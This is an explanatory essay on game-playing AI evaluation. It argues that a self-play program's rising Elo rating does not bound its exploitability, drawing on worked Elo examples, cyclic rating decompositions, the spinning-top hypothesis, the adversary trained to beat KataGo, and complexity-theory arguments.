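# Why rising self-play Elo does not imply low exploitability

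## Elo ratings, best responses and exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against copies of itself. Its best-known product is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

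Developers usually track a self-play program's progress by its Elo rating, a number fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Exploitability, a measure from game theory, is how badly a player does against the opponent best able to beat it. Both measures depend on wins and losses, but a program's rating can rise without its exploitability falling.

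### Self-play and tree search

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In a board game, the policy covers everything the agent does to get from a position to a move, including any calculation. Strictly speaking, the same program therefore has a different policy when it is given more time to calculate.

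An AlphaZero-style program has two parts, which Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, compare to a human player's intuition and simulation. The intuition is a neural network that takes a board position and computes a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. The simulation is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass moves down the tree, favouring moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far and that earlier passes have seldom tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that evaluation in the averages for the moves that led there. After a set number of passes, the program plays the move it has explored most. The number of positions it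 examines before each move is its number of visits. With one visit, the program does no search and plays directly from the network's output.

AlphaZero trained by playing both sides of each game, running 800 search simulations for every move. The training procedure then used the finished games to adjust the network, moving its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted result closer to the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets. The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours. According to Gleave and colleagues, self-play works so well partly because both players are always at the same level, so the learner never faces an opponent far too strong or too weak to learn from.

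### The Elo formula

Win rate doesn't measure progress in self-play, because a program playing its own copy wins half its games throughout training. Reward against other opponents is also a poor measure, because it depends on how good those opponents are. Unity's *ELO Rating System* gives this as the reason to track Elo instead, and adds that the value "should steadily increase" if training goes correctly.

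For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that A wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, which is ten wins for every loss. A draw usually counts as half a win. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody doesn't change any prediction, and at least one player's rating has to be set by agreement to fix the scale.

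*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that play fighting games such as Street Fighter, uses the standard method of updating Elo ratings after each game. A player's rating changes by k × (result − p), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the player's predicted chance of winning, and k sets the size of the step. With k = 32, a player who starts 200 points ahead of the opponent gains about 8 points by winning and drops about 24 by losing.

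It helps to ask where this process settles. Suppose the opponents' ratings stay put, A meets opponent j in a fraction q_j of its games, and w(A, j) is A's true win rate against j. A's rating stops drifting when its gains and losses cancel, and that happens when

Σ q_j · w(A, j) = Σ q_j · p(A, j),

with p(A, j) the win rate that the formula predicts. The left side is A's average score over its opponent pool, meaning the set of opponents together with how often each of them turns up. A's results against particular opponents enter only through that sum. Programs that fit all the ratings in one go, such as the widely used BayesElo, arrive at nearly the same condition, with a correction for small amounts of data.

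### Who the opponents are

A rating curve starts from checkpoints, which are versions of an agent saved at different points in training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a run of a million training steps with a checkpoint after every thousand. Some of these checkpoints must then play games against opponents to get ratings.

Checkpoints mostly get their Elo ratings by playing each other. For the AlphaZero curves, Silver and colleagues held a tournament at one second per move between versions of AlphaZero from various points in training and one outside program (Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaGo Lee in Go). The outside program's published rating fixed the scale. Almost a decade later, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses much the same procedure to compare training methods on chess and a small Go board. It runs each method five times, plays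 every checkpoint from every run against every other, and rates them all on one Elo scale.

Some games have no players with established ratings to calibrate new agents against. *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of AlphaZero-style training on Nim, therefore gave each new agent an initial rating of 1,000 and played it against all the previously stored agents. The ratings generally rose during training, but *Impartial Games* notes that they are relative to the pool of agents that self-play generated.

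A much larger case is KataGo, an open-source Go program and the best-known target for agents trained to beat one fixed opponent. Its public training run has used volunteers' computers since November 2020 and has produced about 106 million training games. The Elo curve is based on about 2.1 million separate rating games, in which both sides get the same number of visits. KataGo's developers include a variety of networks in these games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but they warn that the ratings may still be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets".

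An alternative is to rate every checkpoint against a fixed outside opponent. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) does this with Stockfish at limited strength as the only member of the rating pool. One checkpoint scored 31% against a Stockfish setting rated 2,470. The Elo formula converts that score to a deficit of 139 points, which gives the checkpoint a rating of 2,331.

The same experiment shows how much a rating depends on search, which makes a rating hard to interpret without the number of searches per move. From checkpoint 900 to checkpoint 1020, the rating rose by 16 points when the program made 64 searches per move and fell by 52 when it made 400. Each match had only 100 games, so either change could be luck. But moving any one checkpoint from 64 searches to 400 added more than 300 points, measured against a stronger Stockfish.

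*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) cites ratings for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, of 3,055 for the network alone and 5,185 with tree search. Taken literally, that gap of 2,130 points means that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000, which presumably nobody has tested. Large Elo gaps are calculated by adding up smaller gaps between players who are closer in strength, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that differences in strength add up.

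Placing a program on the human scale requires the same sort of addition. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated KataGo's human-scale rating by starting from a different program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and adding a series of rating gaps between programs. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on Elo being transitive at high levels of play, so that a player who beats B should also beat anyone B beats.

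### Best response, game value and exploitability

Nothing described so far depends on what a perfect opponent would do. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, observes that the optimal policy for a single agent is usually the one with the greatest expected reward, but that with several agents it may make more sense to define optimality as an equilibrium. With several agents, a policy's expected reward is undefined until the other players are specified.

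The definitions are simplest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and a coin toss decides who plays which side. Let w(π, σ) be the expected score of policy π against policy σ. The two players' scores always add to 1, so w(π, σ) + w(σ, π) = 1.

A best response to π is a policy that scores highest against it:

BR(π) = argmax_σ w(σ, π).

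Here π is fixed, while σ ranges over every policy the rules of the game allow. The best response can exploit every pattern in π's play, but it cannot predict the outcomes of π's random choices. It may play poorly against other opponents.

The game value is the score that a player can guarantee with perfect play:

v = max_π min_σ w(π, σ).

The order of the two operations matters. The player first chooses π, then faces the worst possible opponent for it. The value is 0.5 because the coin toss puts both players in the same situation and their scores add up to 1. A first-move advantage doesn't change this, because each player has it half the time.

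An equilibrium strategy is a policy π* that secures at least the game value against any opponent, so w(π*, σ) ≥ 0.5 for every σ. When both players use such a policy, neither can do better by switching to another, and the pair is called a Nash equilibrium. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that perfectly played chess is a draw, in which case two equilibrium players would draw every game.

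Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee:

e(π) = max_σ w(σ, π) − 0.5.

Exploitability is the best response's win rate minus the game value. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0, and a policy that loses every game to its best response has exploitability 0.5, the highest possible. Wang and colleagues define exploitability the same way. Li and colleagues do too in *FightLadder*, but they report the raw win rate of the opponent trained against each agent, so a reported 0.90 there corresponds to 0.40 here.

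Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing a best response. Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, too many for any computer to do this. Researchers instead train an opponent, called the adversary, solely to beat a fixed agent, called the victim, and measure how well it does. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), the adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim, so the victim does not learn from the games.

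An adversary can only establish a lower bound on its victim's exploitability. If it wins 80% of its games, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3, because a best response would do at least as well. If it fails, a better adversary may still exist. This is one reason Tseng and colleagues also consider training-compute robustness, which is how much computation it takes to train an adversary that defeats a given agent. For many purposes, a victim that loses only to adversaries trained with an enormous amount of computation is more robust than one that loses to an adversary trained with little.

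### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out both measures by hand. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, paper beats rock, and identical moves draw.

Suppose three opponents appear equally often in a pool, and one always plays rock, one always paper and one always scissors. By symmetry, all three have the same rating, say 1,000. An agent that always plays rock draws with the rock player, loses to the paper player and beats the scissors player, so its average score is (0.5 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.5. The Elo formula predicts an average score of 0.5 against opponents with the same rating, so the agent is also rated 1,000.

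An agent that picks each move with probability one third wins, draws and loses equally often against each of the three opponents. Its expected score is therefore also 0.5, and its rating is also 1,000.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to the agent that always plays rock is to always play paper, which wins every game, so the agent's exploitability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every reply to the uniform mixture scores exactly 0.5 on average, so its exploitability is 0. The uniform mixture is the equilibrium strategy of the game.

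Agents between these extremes have intermediate exploitability. An agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each also averages 0.5 against the pool. An opponent that always plays paper beats this agent's rock, draws with its paper and loses to its scissors, for an average score of 0.5 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.625.

| Agent | Average score against the pool | Rating | Best response's score | Exploitability |
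|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| One third each | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every mixture of the three moves has the same rating in this pool, because each move averages 0.5 against the pool and so does any mixture of them.

Other strategies can score higher than the equilibrium strategy against particular opponents. Against an agent that always plays rock, the equilibrium strategy earns half the points on average, while always playing paper earns all of them. The equilibrium strategy guarantees an average of at least half the points against any opponent, but this guarantee earns no extra rating points in a pool without opponents that exploit other strategies.

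Rock-paper-scissors is a toy game, and rating and exploitability might be more closely linked in Go and chess, but the general claim is that a rising rating, however long it rises, does not by itself put an upper bound on exploitability. A rating depends on an average, Σ q_j · w(π, j), over the opponents in some pool, whereas exploitability depends on a maximum, max_σ w(σ, π), over every opponent the rules allow, including those outside the pool. Gleave and colleagues call the corresponding qualities average-case capability and worst-case robustness.

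## Theory: why a rating cannot bound the worst case

Average and maximum are easiest to compare when both describe losses. A policy π loses a share w(σ, π) of the points to an opponent σ, so its average loss against a pool is

L(π) = Σ q_j · w(j, π).

Its maximum loss is

M(π) = max_σ w(σ, π) = 0.5 + e(π).

If the opponents' ratings stay fixed, an agent's rating is L on another scale, and it rises as the average loss falls. An average can't exceed a maximum, so L ≤ M, and a bad rating sets a lower bound on M. For example, an agent that gives up 70% of the points to its pool has an exploitability of at least 0.2. Developers would instead like to infer a low maximum from a good rating.

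That inference needs the best response to be in the pool. Suppose it plays a fraction q* of the games. Those games alone add q* · M to the average loss, and the other games can't add less than zero, so

M ≤ L / q*.

No loss can exceed 1, so the inequality is informative only when q* is larger than L. An agent that scores 80% against its pool has L = 0.2. If the best response plays a quarter of the games, M is at most 0.8. If it plays a tenth of them, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out. An agent that breaks even with its pool has L = 0.5, so the best response would have to play more than half the games for the bound to be informative. A pool of checkpoints almost certainly doesn't contain the best response, in which case q* is 0 and there is no bound.

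A full table of results is more informative than a rating because it shows a heavy loss to one opponent even if that opponent rarely plays. But like a rating, it covers only the opponents included.

A rating could be used to predict results against opponents outside the rating pool if the Elo formula held for every pair of policies in the game. The best response to any agent would then be the highest-rated policy, and exploitability would depend only on the rating gap to that policy, so a program would become less exploitable as its rating rose. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) makes the equivalent point about training, that if performance is simply a difference in ratings, the choice of opponent "makes no difference to the solution". Much of the theory is therefore about how far real games depart from this ideal.

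### A weakness that ordinary games rarely reach

An agent could be exactly as good as its pool except in one kind of position, from which it always loses. If a fraction q of ordinary games reach such a position, the agent loses those games and averages 0.5 in the rest, so its overall score is 0.5 × (1 − q). With q = 0.01 the score is 0.495, an Elo deficit of about 3.5 points.

In games without draws, the standard error of a score near 0.5 after n games is 0.5/√n, so a shortfall of 0.005 equals two standard errors after 40,000 games. With q = 0.001, the rating loss drops to about 0.35 points, and the shortfall takes about 4 million games to equal two standard errors. Even then, the measured shortfall would reach two standard errors only about half the time. KataGo's whole public Elo curve, which covers many networks, is based on about 2.1 million games.

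An opponent that steers every game into the weak position wins every game, so the agent's exploitability is 0.5, the maximum. Steering may not always work, since the agent chooses half the moves. If an opponent can force the position in a share s of its games and breaks even in the rest, it scores 0.5 + s/2, so exploitability is at least s/2. The rating depends instead on q, which describes opponents that aren't trying to reach the position, and s can be 1 even when q is tiny.

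Now suppose the agent improves by 100 points in all other positions. Without the weakness, it would score 0.640 against its old pool. With the weakness at q = 0.01, it scores 0.634, which puts it 95 points above the pool. It started about 3.5 points below, so its rating rises by almost 99 points instead of 100. At q = 0.001, the rise is 99.9 points. If the weakness appeared only during this stretch of training, the rating would still rise by 95 points at q = 0.01 and 99.5 points at q = 0.001.

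*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) makes much the same argument about reinforcement-learning agents in general. It calls standard testing highly inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures and warns that it can create a "false sense of safety". It instead proposes adversarial testing, which deliberately looks for failures.

### Why self-play can leave the weakness in place

Self-play corrects a mistake only if training games reach the relevant position and the opponent then punishes the mistake. The opponent is a copy of the agent with the same network, so if the network wrongly evaluates the position as safe for the agent, the copy's search finds no advantage in the moves that lead there and seldom plays them. If a game reaches the position anyway, the copy may well miss the winning continuation. The result then agrees with the wrong evaluation, and training on it reinforces the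 error.

Rating games have the same problem, because the opponents are usually checkpoints from the same run or programs trained in a similar way. If they cannot exploit the mistake either, it lowers the rating by even less than the 3.5 or 0.35 points worked out above, and perhaps not at all.

This argument is limited by how much self-play corrects during training. AlphaZero's chess version trained on 44 million games, so a position that occurs once in a thousand games would have come up about 44,000 times. If the agent lost every one of those games, the network would presumably learn to avoid the position. Wang and colleagues credit self-play with this tendency to find easy exploits and train the program to resist them. The weaknesses that remain after long training should mostly be ones that copies almost never reach or fail to exploit, so a pool of copies is poorly suited to finding them.

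### Chained ratings

The weakness in the example at least lowers the rating by a few points. Some ways of calculating Elo can produce large rating gains when there is no real improvement.

Suppose a developer rates each new checkpoint only by a match against the previous one. B beats A 75% of the time, C beats B 75% of the time, and the next checkpoint, which plays exactly like A, beats C 75% of the time. The Elo formula converts each 75% win rate to a gain of 191 points, so the ratings are 0, 191, 382 and 573. The last checkpoint is rated 573 points above A even though the two play identically.

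The formula multiplies the odds along the chain, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so it predicts that A would beat an identical copy of itself in 27 of 28 games. A full round robin between A, B and C reveals the error, because each scores 75% against one opponent and 25% against the other, and all three get the same rating.

Self-play training can cycle in this way. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) describe self-play as repeatedly searching for an agent that beats the current one. This method relies on the assumption that an agent which beats its immediate predecessor also beats all earlier ones. When that assumption fails, they write, "applying a sequence of local improvements can result in no improvement at all".

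Leela Zero, an open-source Go program trained by self-play, is a real example of chained ratings. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) describes several runs of it on a 7×7 board in which every training phase produced at least one network that solidly beat the previous best and replaced it. *SAI* cites this as a sign that the Elo model is too simple for Go. Real progress on such a small board must have a limit, so some of these networks had probably learned little more than how to beat their predecessor.

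On the full 19×19 board, the Leela Zero project also calculated Elo only against the previous best network. A contributor to the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* illustrates the inflation with rough figures. ELF, a fixed outside program, beat version 144 in about 85% of games. Version 144 was rated around 11,300, which put ELF at 11,600. Version 150 was rated 11,530, so it should have lost to ELF only 60% of the time, but it lost about 80%. Measured against ELF, the program had gained about 60 points over those six versions, roughly a quarter of the 230 points by which its rating rose. *SAI* also says that tests against fixed opponents and much older networks confirmed real progress on the full board.

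Part of this inflation comes from gating matches rather than cycles. In many projects, a new network must win a gating match to replace the current best. Suppose the threshold is 55% of 400 games. A network only as strong as the current best passes by luck about one time in forty, and the chain then records a gain of at least 35 Elo points. It records no corresponding loss when a candidate fails. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a study of Go self-play that rated new networks by gating matches alone, says this "clearly yields a positive bias" and adds a calibrated estimate.

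Round robins help with both problems. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) took 32 finished models from self-play on small board games, added a random player, and had every pair play 20 times. It describes these ratings as more informative than the Elo recorded during training, because self-play biases the latter. On 5×5 Connect Four, the training Elo fell even though the networks' prediction errors were also falling. *SAI* found that a fixed panel of opponents gives almost the same results as a round robin with much less computation.

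### The part of a results table that Elo leaves out

A round robin corrects the arithmetic of the chain, but it still reduces a table of results to one number per player. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) work out exactly what information this loses.

Their method starts by converting each win rate into log-odds. In Elo units, if i beats j with probability p_ij, the gap between them is

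G_ij = 400 · log10(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)).

A win rate of 64% is a gap of 100 points, and 76% is a gap of 200. Let r_i be the average of player i's gaps, counting a zero against itself. The table then splits into

G_ij = (r_i − r_j) + C_ij.

The differences r_i − r_j are the transitive part, which a single list of ratings can represent. The remainder C is the cyclic part. Each player's entries in C add up to zero, so any positive entries against some opponents are offset by negative entries against others.

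Suppose X beats Y 76% of the time, Y beats Z 76% of the time and X beats Z 64% of the time. Averaging these results gives X, Y and Z ratings of 100, 0 and −100.

| Pair | Observed gap | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Y over Z | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Z over X | −100 | −200 | 100 |

In the cyclic column, X has an extra 100 points against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo can reproduce a results table exactly only if the cyclic part is zero, which requires G_ij + G_jk + G_ki = 0 for every three players, but the sum for X, Y and Z is 300.

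Many different tables therefore give the same ratings. Ordinary Elo fitting matches each player's total score, and X scores 0.76 + 0.64 = 1.4 from one game against each opponent. X could also total 1.4 by scoring 90% against Y and 50% against Z, or 100% against Y and 40% against Z. If Y's score against Z rises to 90% in the first case or 100% in the second, the ratings are still 100, 0 and −100. X stays 200 points above Z even in the second case, where Z wins most of their games.

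The number of possible cycles grows quickly with the size of the pool. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part of a table for m players has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 dimensions. The ratings account for the other m − 1. For 100 checkpoints, the cyclic part has 4,851 dimensions and the ratings account for 99. Results can deviate from the ratings along any of the cyclic dimensions, but the deviations might all be small.

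Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo ratings to results among seven versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. Three of these programs formed a cycle: Zen, a version of AlphaGo with a value network, and one with a policy network. The Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings between them. An extended rating, which adds two numbers per player to represent cycles, gave the right favourite in all three.

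| Pairing | Observed | Elo | Extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Near-duplicates in the pool also distort ratings, and checkpoints from one self-play run may be near-duplicates. In a pool of three programs where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time, all three have equal ratings. Adding a second copy of C gives B two opponents it nearly always beats. A standard Elo fit then puts B about 180 points above A, even though A still beats B 99% of the time.

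*Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes Nash averaging. This method treats the results table as a game in which each side picks a player, and it weights the opponents by an equilibrium of that game. The two copies of C then share the weight that C had alone, and no program is rated above another. Nash averaging is therefore closer to a worst-case measure than Elo is, but the paper acknowledges that the method is only as good as its data. It can't assign weight to an opponent missing from the table.

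No finite pool of agents solves this problem. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) extend the split into transitive and cyclic parts from tables to whole games, covering every agent that a given kind of network could represent. They argue that a finite population cannot support strong conclusions about the whole game without further assumptions about it. In a pool containing only rock and paper, for example, paper looks like a plain improvement. Whenever one agent loses to another, it may belong to a cycle whose other members are missing from the pool.

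### Elo also assumes additivity

The table for X, Y and Z has a cyclic part, but the players don't form a cycle, because X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z. Besides a consistent order, Elo assumes that gaps add up, so that 200 points from X to Y and 200 from Y to Z make 400 from X to Z. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can rank players wrongly because of a failure of this additivity alone.

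In their example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 with the same probability γ, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ. If γ is 0.55, δ is 0.95 and each pair plays once, player 1's expected score is 1.10 points and player 2's is 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo therefore ranks player 2 higher, even though player 1 beats it 55% of the time. In a full round robin, Elo ranks player 2 above player 1 whenever γ is below (1 + δ)/3.

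Nobody in the group beats player 1, while player 2 loses 55% of its games to player 1. A training run that went from player 1's policy to player 2's would gain rating but become more exploitable within the group, even though the table contains no cycles.

Bertrand and colleagues instead give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v, and predict i's win probability against j from v_i · v_j · (u_i − u_j). A player with high consistency reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. This method ranks player 1 correctly. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a four-player example that this method also ranks incorrectly, and recovers the correct order by transforming the win rates before fitting Elo.

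Bertrand and colleagues' results on human games were fairly reassuring for Elo's users. They applied their model to more than 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess. In their model, chess was fully transitive for pairs that had met more than 80 times. The strategy game StarCraft II looked less transitive, even for pairs that had met more than 200 times. Games between computer players may be less transitive than games between humans. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the statistical model behind Elo poorly fitted results between about 200 chess programs. It also notes that transitivity is hard to test because most pairs of players in large datasets have never met.

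### The spinning top

The chess result points to a serious objection, which is that cycles may exist but hardly matter among strong players. If so, a very high rating would be good evidence of robustness. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case for this objection.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" describes a game's strategies as forming the shape of a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the amount of cycling at that height. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle is wide because players of moderate ability have many styles that counter one another. Near the top, few of those styles remain, and results depend mainly on skill.

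In the simplest version, the strategies fall into numbered layers, with layer 1 the strongest. Every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a single layer. The number of strategies per layer increases from the top to the middle, then decreases towards the bottom.

This would make ratings much more useful. Each time a program climbed a layer, a whole class of opponents would no longer be able to beat it. It could still lose heavily to something above it, so its exploitability might remain high until it reached the top. But only a program of at least its own general strength could exploit it, not a weak player with one good trick. The geometry would also explain why self-play succeeds. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an agent able to beat every member of a sufficiently varied training population must be a real improvement. If little variety remains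 near the top, a small population is enough, perhaps even a single copy.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves a theorem about cycles in the wide middle of the top. In the proof, players use their early moves to encode an identity number. Each then looks up the pair of numbers in a prearranged table and plays to win or to lose accordingly. In Go, each player can encode about 1,000 bits by placing stones on one half of the board. That is enough to realize any win-loss table for 2^1000 strategies, including a single cycle of that length, but these strategies play terribly. The claim that the strongest strategies have few cycles is a hypothesis supported by experiments.

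Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents per board game by running standard search algorithms at different depths and with different random seeds, and included some agents that tried to lose. To measure width, they grouped the agents into Nash clusters. They found an equilibrium mixture of all the agents, set aside the agents in it as the strongest cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at middling strength and smaller among the strongest and weakest agents. Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, did not fit this pattern.

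Results from human games are consistent with the hypothesis. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) analysed a billion Lichess games and found the most cycling at the middle ratings, where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar profile in human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

This evidence is indirect for a program like KataGo. The experiments covered Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and even on 3×3 the strongest cluster contained more than one strategy. The StarCraft II data came from 900 agents in the training league of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, and Czarnecki and colleagues say that it may show the geometry of that league rather than of StarCraft II itself. More importantly, none of the board-game agents was built to beat a particular opponent. Like the people on Lichess, they were general players of varying strength. These samples would therefore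 miss weak specialists that each beat one strong program, even if the game contained a great many.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* mentions the danger that a training algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that beats them. It gives examples from AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program, and suggests that cycles may affect algorithms more than they affect people.

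### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues found such a specialist in full-sized Go. They trained an adversary that wins most games against KataGo at superhuman settings but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. They regard such a cycle as the sign of a true exploit, because an adversary that was simply better at Go than KataGo would beat the amateurs too.

Under strict layering, no player loses to one in a lower layer. The adversary beats KataGo, the amateurs beat the adversary, and KataGo beats the amateurs, so all three must share one layer. Professionals, who beat amateurs and lose to KataGo, must be in it too. That layer would stretch from ordinary club players to a program far stronger than any human, and a player that improved from one end to the other could still lose to any of the opponents in between.

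Czarnecki and colleagues say that the spinning top's layers only approximate real games, and their theorem about Nash clusters compares whole clusters, so a weaker strategy can still sometimes beat a stronger one. On this reading, the geometry describes general players, and Elo may predict their results against each other well. But exploitability takes the maximum over all strategies, so one such exception is enough to make it high.

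The other reply is that KataGo might not be near the top. Perfect play in Go could be so much better that even superhuman programs are still in the wide part, where the hypothesis predicts cycles. This would be consistent with the proposed geometry, but a high rating would no longer be a reason to trust a program. Elo measures differences between players and has no fixed upper limit, so a rating doesn't show how far a program is from the narrow part.

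## Theory: why one winning reply is easier to find than an equilibrium

KataGo's adversary can win without playing Go well because it only has to beat KataGo. In the notation used so far, an agent π is exploitable if w(σ, π) > 0.5 for some σ, and it is an equilibrium strategy if w(σ, π) ≤ 0.5 for every σ. An attacker therefore needs to find only one σ that beats a given π, while a developer who wants an unexploitable agent has to find a π that no σ beats.

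### Freezing the opponent

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a single learner in an environment with stable rules. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the learner's action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. Self-play doesn't fit this model because what follows a move also depends on the opponent, so the probabilities change whenever the opponent learns.

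Freezing the opponent's policy stops the adversary's problem from shifting. Each turn then consists of the adversary's move and the opponent's reply, drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the position. This makes the game a single-agent environment whose optimal policy is the best response, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can look for it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on this fact.

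Wang and colleagues call this kind of training victim-play. Their adversary learns only from the turns on which it moved, since learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. During tree search, a self-play program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary has to query KataGo's network instead.

A fixed opponent can still be hard to learn to beat. A randomly initialized adversary loses almost every game against a strong program, so it learns very little from the results about which of its moves were better. Wang and colleagues addressed this by training the adversary first against earlier checkpoints of KataGo with less search, and moving to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold.

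Reducing the game to one player also helps less if the opponent has a long memory. According to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), learning a best response is as easy as ordinary single-agent learning when the opponent's moves depend only on the current state. When they can depend on the whole history of the game, it can be as hard as "parity with noise". In that problem, a learner sees strings of bits, each labelled by whether a hidden set of positions contains an odd or even number of 1s, and must identify the positions even though some labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

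A simpler example is a Go player that plays perfectly, except that it resigns if its opponent's first ten moves match a secret sequence. Its policy is fixed, and a best response wins every game by playing that sequence. But there are about 10^25 possible sequences, so an attacker who can only play games against it will practically never find the right one.

AlphaZero-style programs choose their moves from the current position and perhaps a few preceding ones, so they are much more like the memoryless opponent. The algorithms for that case are efficient relative to the number of states, but Go has far too many states for this to guarantee anything. Experiments are needed to determine whether training finds an exploit in a particular program.

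### One game record against ten billion lines

Suppose a game lasts exactly 20 moves, ten by each player, with ten choices at every move, and an agent always plays the same move in the same position. The record of one game that the agent lost is enough to prove that it can lose. Anyone can check the record by replaying the moves, running the agent at each of its ten turns to confirm that it plays the recorded move, and looking at the result.

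Proving that the agent is unbeatable takes far more work. Its own moves are fixed, but the opponent has ten choices on each of ten turns, so there are 10^10 lines of play to check, and a loss in any of them would disprove the claim. At a million lines per second, the check takes just under three hours. In a game of 40 moves, the losing record is only twice as long, but checking all 10^20 lines would take about three million years.

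All those lines are for a single candidate strategy. A developer still looking for an unbeatable strategy also has to choose the agent's moves. The whole 20-move game has 10^20 lines, although a good search algorithm can skip most of them.

Finding a game that the agent loses is harder than checking one. If one line in a million beats the agent, an opponent that moves at random needs about a million games on average to find one, and an opponent that learns from earlier games should need fewer. Failing to find such a line proves much less than finding one. If the agent is unbeaten in ten million random games, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three lines in ten million beat it. In a game with ten billion lines, that could still leave about 3,000 that beat the agent, and a best response needs only one.

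Sometimes a short argument covers every line of play. In Cram, the players take turns placing dominoes on a grid, and whoever can't move loses. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Demaine and Hearn's survey of the complexity of games, shows that the second player can win when both sides of the board are even by answering each domino with its mirror image through the centre. If the first player had room for a domino, the second player has room for its image. Nobody has found a comparable argument for chess or Go.

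When an agent chooses some moves at random, one lost game shows only that it can lose, so the evidence has to be a match of many games. If an adversary wins 80 games out of 100, the standard error is four percentage points, so the adversary almost certainly wins more than half the time. Anyone with copies of both programs can repeat the match.

### The gap on larger boards

Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the board. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time limited by some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem of deciding whether an opponent can beat a given agent is in NP if the agent is fast and deterministic and the game's length has a polynomial limit, because the record of a game the opponent wins is such a proof.

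By contrast, a player has a winning strategy only if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. Demaine and Hearn explain that this alternation between choosing one move and handling every reply links two-player games to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

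In their survey, the standard one-player puzzles of bounded length are NP-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in NP. Standard two-player games of bounded length are PSPACE-complete. Two-player games that can last much longer because positions can recur are often EXPTIME-complete, which means every algorithm for them needs exponential time in the worst case.

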